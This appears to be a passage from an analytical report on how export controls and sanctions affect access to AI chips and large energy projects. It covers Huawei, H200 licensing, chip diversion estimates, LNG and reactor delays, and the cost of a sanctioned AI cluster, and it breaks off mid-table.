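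Huawei says it now uses memory of its own design. It has no memory factory, so another company must be involved, but Huawei doesn't say which. The design connects the memory layers by bonding whole wafers together, rather than by the usual method. This requires very precise alignment and could reduce the number of usable chips. Samples of the earlier Ascend 910C contained processor parts from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei's past output therefore overstates what China could make by itself, and it is hard to tell how much that has changed without knowing who makes the new memory.

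### Washington allowed the H200, then Beijing held it up

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its controls slightly. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the department will consider sales to China case by case if a chip is no more capable than roughly an Nvidia H200, which is two generations behind Rubin. For each chip model, the maker can ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the maker must show that the sale won't delay American orders. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that chips passing through the United States on the way to China faced a 25% tariff, and that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers.

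The Chinese government then restricted the imports because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in autumn 2026, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If all 600,000 chips had been sold that quarter, each would have cost only $4,000, far below any plausible price. Probably either most of them had not yet been sold or the anonymous sources overstated the number.

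Chinese companies have turned to weaker chips that need no special permission. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. The size of the orders suggests that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products even when they can't get the best ones.

### What Russia and Iran have

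The January rule doesn't help Russia or Iran. It applies only to users in China and Macau, and the department still presumes that it will refuse licences for other countries under a US arms embargo.

Russia's best-documented AI machines date from before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The TOP500 list of November 2021 included three from the internet company Yandex and two from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The Yandex machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s in total, equivalent in computing power to about 1,200 H100s, the model that followed the A100.

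Russia has since bought more accelerators. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August that year. This server model holds eight accelerators, so the shipments would have contained nearly 8,900, more than twice Yandex's total in 2021. The servers cost about $270,000 each, close to the ordinary price, though the Russian buyers may have paid more to traders further along the route.

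In 2024 the Russian government set a target of one exaflop for the country's supercomputers by 2030, about 14 times the 2022 level. A single American supercomputer, Frontier, passed that target in 2022. President Putin has also told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Working with China may not bring Russia many chips, because Huawei can't meet Chinese demand. Huawei's Xu said the company planned no large-scale exports but might supply limited quantities to some countries in urgent need, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

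Iran announced a supercomputer called Simorgh in 2021 and gave its speed as 0.56 petaflops. That is tiny by current standards, since one server with eight H100s has about the same peak speed on high-precision arithmetic. Simorgh is poor evidence of what Iran may have bought since, and a buyer under sanctions has little reason to publicise new purchases.

### How many chips reach barred buyers

The largest estimates of diverted AI chips concern China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China in violation of US controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

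Epoch AI first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that may never have arrived and undetected cases. Its median assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It combined this estimate with a second one, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells.

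Two cases account for nearly 90% of the 282,000. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, though the indictment says only $510 million of it reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could count only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be another explanation. The total could change considerably if either allegation is wrong.

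Other estimates are of a similar size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a cumulative total equivalent to 452,000 H100s. The estimates aren't independent, though, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may come from ordinary customs errors, but it is large enough to make the lower estimates credible.

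The cases of the Siemens turbines and Iranian pressure gauges left it unclear whether a barred country could obtain tens of thousands of units, but China evidently did. A single buyer usually got far fewer at once. Sellers described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips and one of 2,000, and an order worth $120 million was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. China may therefore have enough chips for several large clusters without any one company having enough for one.

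### What diverted chips cost

A few of the cases Epoch AI collected include both the manufacturer's price and the resale price. The table also includes the H200 price that CNA reported for October 2026, and compares it with the price from an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. That order appears in the indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

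| Sale | Manufacturer's price per chip | Price in China per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips | $37,500 | $48,000 | 1.3 |
| About 2,000 chips | $25,000 | $51,500 | 2.1 |
| One H200 server on offer, October 2026 | About $35,000, using the H100 order | $112,500 | 3.2 |

Epoch AI puts resale prices generally at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Small purchases can be cheaper. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group. The chips were part of larger contracts, so the price per chip may not be exact.

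The H200 offer is probably a poor guide to the sanctions premium. The H200 is a better chip than the H100, and the price had tripled in a year when demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Even unsanctioned customers were offering twice the regular price for scarce manufacturing inputs, according to IFP, another Washington think tank. But Beijing's import restrictions must also have pushed the price up, because hundreds of thousands of H200s were just outside the mainland. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy, were on offer for about $3 million.

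### Prosecutors arrive after the servers

US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company on 1 October 2026 and accused him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, the buyers had the chips for about two years before the arrest. Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine people a month earlier over exports of Nvidia's B300.

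An indictment can still reduce later supply, since it closes a route and frightens other traders. Epoch AI expects the recent disruption of several large operations to have some effect. In November 2026, the Commerce Department also began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempted companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. The requirement covers legal trade as well, so some of the burden will fall on honest buyers in those countries.

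### Renting computers abroad

A company can also rent accelerators by the hour in a foreign data centre, sending its data there and receiving the results over the internet. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that no one could legally sell to it at home, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that chips equivalent to 20 million H100s were sold from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of those H100 equivalents were available for rent. Renters don't need to import anything, build a power station or raise the full purchase price upfront.

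The United States restricted remote access to its AI chips abroad on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more computing power than about 750 H100s to companies from embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that share work are counted together, so a tenant can't get around the limit by renting a little from each of several linked sites.

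Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Renting costs less to start than buying equipment, but a government can stop it more easily. A tenant who loses access to a data centre keeps only its data and trained models, whereas Arctic LNG 2 kept the equipment it had received before its own deadline.

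A small customer can still rent compute below the limit. That may be enough to run a model for a few thousand users or train a modest one, but it is far too little to train a frontier model.

### How chips differ from turbines

The first difference is size. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 accelerators would weigh around 160 tonnes and fit into two large cargo aircraft. Satellites can follow Arctic LNG 2's huge power modules across an ocean but can't identify a server inside an aircraft. The transformers and cooling equipment that a cluster also needs are much bulkier.

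A cluster works best with identical chips because training divides the calculations among accelerators that repeatedly exchange results, and the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Engineers can combine different chip models, but this takes extra work and usually wastes some capacity. A missing chip doesn't stop the whole cluster the way a missing turbine can stop an LNG train, so a builder can start with the accelerators it has and add more.

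Very few factories can make these chips. TSMC produces Nvidia's best processors, and three companies produce nearly all the memory. Thousands of traders may resell the finished chips, but governments can restrict the original supply with the cooperation of only a handful of companies. IFP reports that orders for all the main inputs far exceeded supply in 2026, so a barred buyer faces competition from rich American companies as well as the controls.

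Accelerators also depend on software. Most AI developers learned to write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and must adapt and test those programs before they run well on an Ascend. Huawei's chip subsidiary says software was the main obstacle for its customers but has become much less of one over the past 18 months. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has worked with Ascend chips for more than a year and has published tools for others to use them. But the subsidiary has a commercial interest in saying the problem has eased, and the high price of smuggled Nvidia servers suggests that many customers still find it hard to switch.

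Chips also become outdated much faster than turbines. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a cluster equal to 1% of one year's sales would equal only 0.4% of the next year's. Older chips still work, and Chinese buyers still paid for A100s in 2024, four years after Nvidia released them. But an owner that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy from its suppliers again every year or two.

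### What a smaller country could copy from China

China could turn away H200s because it had a domestic alternative. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. China also has companies that can spend tens of billions of dollars on hardware and a market large enough to pay for new software. Russia and Iran have none of these on the same scale, so Huawei's progress is weak evidence that they could make their own accelerators.

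A smaller country could more easily copy what China's buyers do. The resale prices and order sizes above involve private traders and companies, and such trade isn't limited to China, since servers also reached Russia through India. But China is an unusually good market for those traders because selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, and journalists found dozens of distributors doing it more or less openly. A smaller country would have fewer traders to choose from and might have to outbid Chinese customers for the same servers.

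It could probably obtain several thousand accelerators this way, as Russia seems to have done in five months of 2024. Obtaining enough for a frontier cluster would be much harder. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is about equal to what a single American company, xAI, had at the end of that year.

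## How much of the delay and cost was due to sanctions

Large projects run late and over budget even in countries without sanctions. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of the thousands of projects in researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's data missed their budget, their schedule or both. Wood Mackenzie's *LNG confronts its demons* reports that Cameron LNG, on the US Gulf Coast, entered commissioning a year late and 23% over budget. Many people would have blamed sanctions if the same thing had happened in Russia. A raw figure such as Bushehr's 12-year delay therefore overstates the effect of sanctions.

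The attributable delay is a fairer measure. It is the lateness that remains after subtracting what is usual for projects of the same kind:

attributable delay = (actual date − planned date) − usual lateness

The attributable cost is likewise the final cost minus the planned cost and the usual overrun. The delay and cost figures both include the effects of anything else unusual about the project, such as a war or an unpaid bill, so neither measures the effect of sanctions alone.

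### What is usual

Cost overruns and delays are best documented for nuclear plants. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, compared actual costs and schedules with the estimates made at the decision to build. The median plant cost 68% more than planned and took 40% longer. Among all nuclear projects, including waste stores, one in five took more than twice as long as planned.

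Average overruns are higher than median overruns because a few very large ones pull the average up. Energy Skeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes a later book by Flyvbjerg, which gives average nuclear overruns of 120% for cost and 65% for time. Hurley describes a Boston University study of 662 energy projects, in which nuclear plants averaged 102.5% over budget.

Cost overruns reported for LNG plants depend heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. EY's *Spotlight on oil and gas megaprojects*, a 2014 study of 365 projects, found that LNG projects cost an average of 70% more than early estimates. EY also compared 20 oil and gas projects with the budgets their owners approved at the final investment decision and found an average overrun of 23%. Wood Mackenzie's *LNG primed for US$200bn capex boom* gives an overrun of 33% for the LNG boom of 2010–14.

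*Billions Over Budget* (Parshley and Belayneh, 2026) found an average cost overrun of 59.7% for operating North American terminals. Parshley and Belayneh wrote for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes public support for these plants, but their figure falls between the other estimates. For gas fields, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Project execution internationally* cites a British review of completed projects in UK waters.

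*Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* (Greig, Techau and colleagues, 2025) provides a check across technologies by compiling data on clean-energy projects finished since 1980.

| Kind of project | Sample | Cost above plan | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (Budzier and colleagues) | 194 for cost, 177 for time | Median 68% | Median 40% of planned time |
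| LNG worldwide (EY) | 50, not all with data | Average 70%, against early estimates | 68% were late |
| LNG worldwide (Wood Mackenzie) | Not stated | Average 33% | 60% were late |
| North American LNG (Parshley and Belayneh) | Over 20 terminals, not all with data | Average 59.7% | About 1–3 years |
| UK oil and gas projects (Norwegian Offshore Directorate) | 38 | Average 35% | Average 10 months |
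| Clean energy except nuclear (Greig and colleagues) | Part of 482 for cost and 401 for time | Average 17% | Average 39% of planned time |

None of the LNG sources gives an average delay in months. If about two-thirds of plants are late, by one to three years each, the average delay across all plants is between about eight months and two years. Twelve months is a reasonable round figure, but the evidence for it is weak.

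Data centres seem to have no comparable public record. The nearest substitute is the record for IT projects, many of which are mainly software. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compares IT projects with 22 other project types. According to Percival's summary of the results, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, only 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, but the 18% that went over by more than half overran by 453% on average.

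For such extreme cases, the researchers fitted a power law, in which the share of projects with a cost ratio above x is proportional to x^−α. They estimated α at 0.92 for IT projects, which means that about 12% (10^−0.92) of the projects in that tail that exceed a given ratio also exceed ten times that ratio. Because α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so there is no stable average overrun to subtract when estimating the effect of sanctions. A data centre may well be more predictable, because it repeats the same halls and racks. Greig and colleagues partly attribute solar power's good record to modular equipment and standard designs.

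### Six delays after the subtraction

If a plan gives only a year, the table measures delay from the end of that year. The usual delay is 12 months for LNG, 10 months for the gas field and 40% of planned construction time for the reactor.

| Project | Planned date | First operation | First sale or full output | Usual lateness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic LNG 2, Train 1 | 2023 | December 2023 | First sale in August 2025 | 12 months | None to first LNG, 8 months to first sale |
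| Arctic LNG 2, Train 2 | 2024 | May 2025 | Full output unconfirmed in early December 2026 | 12 months | None to first LNG, at least 11 months to full output |
| Arctic LNG 2, Train 3 | 2026 | Not before 2028 | None | 12 months | About 12 months if it starts in late 2028 |
| Bushehr 1 | 1999 or 2001 | September 2011 | Full power in 2012 | 2 or 2.8 years | About 10 or 7 years to first power |
| South Pars 11 | 2021 | August 2023 | Half output in October 2026, full output about 2030 | 10 months | About 10 months to first gas |
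| Nord Stream 2 | End of 2019 | Finished in September 2021 | Never sold gas | 1–2 months | About 19 months to completion |

The planned date used here for Train 3 is 2026, which was Novatek's target until May 2021, when its chief executive, Mikhelson, told President Putin that the train would start in 2025 (S&P Global, 2021). Using 2025 instead doubles the remainder to about two years.

Bushehr has by far the largest remainder, but sanctions probably caused a minority of it, since Russian engineers spent years fitting a new reactor into a half-built German plant. The schedule overrun also depends on which target date is used. Against the 1999 target, it was about 235%, which is worse than at least 95% of the nuclear projects in Budzier and colleagues' data. Against the 2001 target, it was about 140%, and roughly one nuclear project in nine did worse.

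South Pars 11 looks only mildly delayed because the table starts with Total's 2017 contract. Iran had hoped to develop the block since the early 2000s, when it was meant to supply the planned Pars LNG plant. The date of full output is also a better measure of the delay than the date of first gas, which required only one relocated platform.

Nord Stream 2 is a better guide to how much delay sanctions caused than averages from other projects. The pipeline was only weeks from completion when its contractor left, so any ordinary delays had already happened, and sanctions can explain nearly all of the 19 months that followed. They are a weaker explanation for the pipeline's lack of sales, because Germany stopped the approval process over Ukraine.

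### First production or first sale

Train 1 started producing LNG in its planned year, so by that measure sanctions did not delay it. It took 4¼ years from the investment decision in September 2019, slightly less than the Energy Institute's average of 4.5 years for onshore plants, which is based on data from the research firm Rystad. But the plant's first customer did not receive its gas until August 2025. In June 2025, S&P Global wrote that sanctions had delayed the start-ups of the first two trains, which is true of Train 1 only if "start-up" means regular exports.

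The table's estimate that sanctions delayed the first sale by eight months is too low, because it subtracts a year of typical construction delay from a plant that its builders finished on time. Treating construction and sales as separate stages is more accurate. Mills and Rashad report in *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* that Golden Pass, a new plant in Texas, started production in March 2026 and shipped its first cargo in April. If a month between production and sale is normal, sanctions explain about 19 of the 20 months that Train 1 took.

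The same mistake can affect estimates for any project that governments sanction late. Washington sanctioned Arctic LNG 2 shortly before it started and Nord Stream 2 weeks before completion. Both were close to success, so subtracting an average project's delay from theirs probably understates the delay that sanctions caused.

### Yamal LNG and Arctic LNG 2

Comparing two similar plants avoids some of these problems. Novatek built both Yamal LNG and Arctic LNG 2 in the same part of the Arctic, under the same chief executive. Yamal had three trains running within a year of its first cargo. Three years after its first train started, Arctic LNG 2 still had only two running, one of them at about half capacity.

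The gap in output is even larger. Yamal exported 18.04 million tonnes in January–November 2026, according to Kommersant. At its rated capacity of 16.5 million tonnes a year, it would have produced about 15.1 million over those 11 months. Arctic LNG 2 exported 4.25 million tonnes, about 7.9 million less than its two trains would have produced at their rated capacity.

That difference is a rough estimate of the extra cost of sanctions to Arctic LNG 2 in 2026, compared with Yamal. It does not measure the total effect of sanctions, because they affect Yamal too. The United States limited Novatek's borrowing in 2014, and S&P Global reports that since March 2025 the EU has banned the transfer of Russian LNG between ships in its ports for delivery elsewhere.

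The plants also differ in ways that have nothing to do with sanctions. Yamal had eight years to fix its early faults, and it sends most of its gas on the shorter route to Europe. Novatek built much of Arctic LNG 2 during a full-scale war, when labour was scarce and Russian interest rates were high. Some Western companies might have left Russia even if they could legally have stayed. But Novatek's managers had already built one Arctic plant, which should have made the second easier to build.

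### Iran and Qatar share a field

*Tehran touts LNG project plans* reports that Qatar used its side of the gas field it shares with Iran to build an LNG industry of 77 million tonnes a year. Iran has never exported LNG. Iran would not have matched Qatar even without sanctions, although the two countries are often compared to show what sanctions can do.

The main reason is that Iran uses most of its gas at home. It produced 257 billion cubic metres in 2021 and consumed 241 billion. By Itayim's figures, a plant making 10.5 million tonnes of LNG a year needs about 13.5 billion cubic metres of gas, so an LNG industry the size of Qatar's would need about 99 billion. Iran would have had to cut its domestic consumption by around 40%. Qatar has a tiny population, so it doesn't have to choose between heating homes and exporting gas.

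A better upper limit is what Iran planned to build. Its three LNG projects of the early 2000s would have made 37 million tonnes a year, less than half of Qatar's capacity. They would still have needed about 48 billion cubic metres of gas a year, three times what Iran had left after domestic use in 2021. Sanctions may have caused some of this shortage, since Iran lost foreign partners who could have helped it produce more and had less reason to save gas it could not export.

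Qatar and Iran also differed in management and history. Qatar gave foreign companies lasting stakes in its plants, and ExxonMobil still owns about a third of two of them. Iran's contracts were less attractive to foreign investors, and the country went through a revolution and an eight-year war with Iraq before Qatar began exporting LNG.

The war of 2026 hit both countries, which makes Qatar useful for judging recent delays. In early February, before the war, state-owned QatarEnergy had already postponed the start of its North Field East expansion to the end of 2026, for reasons that remain unclear, according to Banker's *Катар отлага проекта за разширяване на производството на LNG за 2027-а* (2026). By October it expected the project's first output in early 2027, as EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports. Energy minister Saad al-Kaabi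 was slightly more cautious, forecasting the first half of 2027 in The Straits Times' *Qatar’s energy chief sees LNG expansion start-up in 2027* (2026).

Later trains could be delayed further because their equipment cannot get through the Strait of Hormuz. Missile strikes in March knocked out 12.8 million tonnes a year of Qatar's existing capacity, and QatarEnergy expects repairs to take three to five years, according to LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026). The lost capacity is more than Iran LNG would have had in total. Delays in Iran since February 2026 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of sanctions, because Qatar, which is not under sanctions, also faces long delays.

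### Projects that never started

Sanctions may have had their largest effect on projects that have not been completed, which tables of delays leave out because there is no completion date to compare with the plan. Two of Iran's three LNG projects, Pars LNG (led by Total, with a planned 10 million tonnes a year) and Persian LNG (led by Shell, with 16.2 million), were still at an early stage when their backers abandoned them. Novatek's Murmansk LNG and Ob LNG have also stalled before construction.

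Suppose a country plans ten plants and would finish six of them on time without sanctions. Under sanctions it finishes three, each two years late. Over the first ten years after the planned opening date, those three plants lose 20% of their output, but the country loses 60%, because it gets 24 plant-years of production instead of 60.

Sanctions are not to blame for every abandoned plan, however. Four of the ten plants in the example would have failed anyway. Iran might have dropped one of its projects for lack of gas, and low prices have ended LNG plans in many countries. Greig and colleagues note that their data cover only projects that owners financed and built. Figures for typical overruns therefore also leave out failed projects, although sanctions probably increase the number left out.

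Choosing cases because they failed has the opposite effect. Nord Stream 2 and Iran LNG are well known because sanctions damaged them so badly, while sanctioned projects that had only modest trouble get less attention. Gazprom's small Portovaya plant, for example, has recovered some of its exports by using the same Chinese terminal as Arctic LNG 2, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Trotz US-Sanktionen* (2026).

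To avoid both errors, a researcher would have to list every large project in a country on the day sanctions begin, then follow them all, along with similar projects elsewhere. Nobody seems to have done this for Russia or Iran. The six delays in the table help show how sanctions work, but their average would be a poor estimate of the delay to a typical sanctioned project.

### What sanctions added to the cost

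Published costs for whole projects are even harder to interpret than dates. Iran appears to have paid Russia between $2 billion and $5 billion for Bushehr, which was supposed to cost about $1 billion. The median nuclear overrun would have brought that to $1.68 billion anyway, which leaves between $0.3 billion and $3.3 billion that sanctions might explain. About 40% of nuclear projects in Budzier and colleagues' data overran by at least as much as the low estimate, but only 5–10% overran by as much as the high one. None of the published totals separates the effect of sanctions from the cost of reusing German parts.

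A sanctioned project can look cheaper than the original plan. Press reports in 2017 valued Total's contract for South Pars 11 at about $4.8 billion, while Iran now expects to spend nearly $4 billion. But Iran reused an existing platform, pays local contractors in a currency that has lost most of its value, and has not yet installed the compressors that Total planned.

Estimates of what Russia pays for individual goods are much sounder, but they don't directly give the premium for a whole project, which also depends on how much of the budget the owner still has to spend abroad when sanctions begin. If the remaining foreign purchases make up 30% of the budget and cost 50% more than planned, the whole project costs 15% more. An increase of that size would be hard to detect in an industry where overruns of 23–33% are ordinary.

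In autumn 2026 QatarEnergy borrowed $3 billion from four Chinese banks at half a percentage point above the benchmark, despite the war, EnterpriseAM reports. Yamal's Chinese loans in 2016 cost 3.3 points above their benchmark. Like the earlier comparison with CNOOC, the 2.8-point difference overstates the sanctions premium, because QatarEnergy is a much safer borrower than Yamal was and its loan is ten years shorter.

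There appears to be no credible published estimate of how much sanctions added to the total cost of Arctic LNG 2. Wood Mackenzie's *Deep impact* rates how badly they affected gas production, liquefaction, shipping and sales, but its ratings don't measure cost. Novatek does not seem to have published an up-to-date total either. Even a published total wouldn't show how much sanctions added, because the planned $21.3 billion could have grown without them to $26 billion with EY's 23% overrun, $28 billion with Wood Mackenzie's 33% or $36 billion with EY's 70%. If the final cost were $30 billion, sanctions could have added almost $4 billion or nothing.

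## What the precedents imply for a sanctioned AI cluster

An AI cluster depends on different imports than gas plants and reactors do, so their delays and mark-ups can't simply be applied to it. China can supply nearly everything in a data centre, but not enough good chips and memory. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, judge that China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. A state under Western sanctions would therefore have many possible suppliers for the cheaper parts of a cluster, but very few for the chips and memory, which are the most expensive part.

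### The cluster part by part

The table covers the case where the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all refuse to sell. The count of chip designers comes from IDC and the count of memory makers from Epoch AI. The others are rough judgements.

| Part | Suppliers outside those states | Closest precedent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Eleven Chinese designers, one leading Chinese chip factory | Tianhe-2's replacement chips | Tianhe-2 was a Chinese project, so it didn't have to compete with foreign buyers |
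| Memory | Two Chinese makers, both just starting | Train 2's turbines | A chip maker can redesign once for all its customers |
| Network | Several Chinese makers, including Huawei | Tianhe-2A's Chinese network | A new cluster links many more powerful chips |
| Power plant and transformers | Dozens, mostly Chinese | Train 2's power plant, Akkuyu's substation | A data centre can add small generators one at a time |
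| Cooling | Dozens | Bushehr's cooling machines | No nuclear safety rules apply |
| Building | Domestic builders | Iran LNG's tanks | An empty hall can hold other computers |
| Software and support | Usually one per brand of chip | Bushehr's fuel | Software doesn't run out |
| Staff | Domestic engineers and the chip maker's | Bushehr's Russian specialists | Some can help from abroad |
| Finance | The owner's state, a few Chinese banks | Yamal's Chinese loans | The cluster may earn nothing to repay them |
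| Insurance | Mostly the owner's state | Russian cover for ships | A cluster has no foreign ports to satisfy |
| Users | None needed abroad | Arctic LNG 2's Chinese buyers | The state can use all the output itself |

Suppliers that could sell to a sanctioned AI cluster may be afraid to. CNPC left South Pars 11, and Wison called back a ship carrying modules for Arctic LNG 2. Huawei may be less cautious because it has faced US restrictions on its purchases since 2019 and has little American business left to lose.

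The Chinese chip designers also compete with one another for scarce inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

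Huawei has designed around the missing memory much as Novatek designed around its missing turbines. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950PR uses a slower memory, similar to that in phones, which Chinese factories can already make in quantity. The chip is therefore much better suited to reading a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data, than to writing the answer.

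A foreign buyer would also have to wait behind Chinese companies. The head of Russia's Sberbank has said he hopes to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips, but ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion of Huawei's 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of the stronger 950DT in Inner Mongolia, *Huawei-Aktie* reports, which is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Russia can't make up the shortfall itself, because under its most advanced chipmaking plan it aims for a technology about 25 years old by 2030.

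Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in networking. Its next system will connect up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but distant chips share links that can become congested. The software therefore has to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, which is easier for some models than others.

Power equipment is a smaller problem for an AI cluster than it was for Arctic LNG 2. The Chinese turbines there were too weak to drive a compressor, but a data centre needs turbines only to generate electricity. A cluster with 100 MW of computing power would need about 114 MW in total, using Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.14. Five of those turbines could just supply that. The 482 MW plant that Wison built for Train 2 could run four such clusters.

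*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarises research by the brokerage Bernstein, puts transformers at about 5% of a data centre's cost and cooling at about 4%. Even if transformers cost 50% more, the total would rise by only about 2.5%. But a missing transformer can stop the whole site from operating, just as missing Siemens parts delayed Akkuyu. Russia also has too little electricity to spare. Reuters reported in November 2026 that President Putin had named the power shortage as an obstacle to Russian AI.

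Software and support are harder to replace. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. A buyer in Moscow or Tehran would probably get less help than one of China's leading AI companies. Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* reports that Nvidia says it will not service unlawfully diverted servers. The owner of a diverted cluster would therefore have to make its own repairs.

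The Russian state bank VTB has had a better experience with the cluster of Chinese accelerators it is testing. Its deputy chief executive, Vadim Kulik, says they needed no major modifications and perform well. He also told reporters that Chinese technology is difficult to find, test and import on an industrial scale, according to 24 Kanal's *Навіть чіпи замінили на китайські*. VTB has an interest in praising its own project, so his remark about imports is more convincing than his praise for the accelerators.

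Insurance would matter most if the cluster became a military target. Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Sberbank and the internet company Yandex in October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). A state insurer could pay for the damage, but money would not replace chips that the owner had spent two years collecting. The owner could spread its chips over several sites, though that would slow large training runs.

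### What a 100-megawatt cluster would cost

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives nearly the same split, in which $3 million of every $4.5 million buys a rack of Nvidia chips. At Epoch AI's prices, a 100 MW cluster would cost $3.0 billion for hardware and $1.4 billion for the building, power and cooling equipment, excluding a power station.

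100 MW can support very different amounts of computing power. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents on 946 MW, or roughly 116,000 per 100 MW. The closest Chinese comparison is Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion. That scales to 48,000 H100 equivalents and $3.8 billion per 100 MW. About $2.4 billion of that would be for hardware if the building costs the same as in the United States.

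The table sets out a favourable and an unfavourable case for each buyer. The interest rates, delays and utilisation figures are all assumptions.

| Input | Unrestricted buyer | Diverted Western chips | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware at the normal price | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| H100 equivalents on paper | 116,000 | 116,000 | 48,000 |
| Mark-up on hardware | None | 80% or 175% | 40% or 120% |
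| Interest rate | 6% or 10% | 6% or 18% | 6% or 18% |
| Delay | None or 1 year | 1 or 3 years | 1 or 3 years |
| Utilisation | 80% or 60% | 70% or 50% | 60% or 40% |

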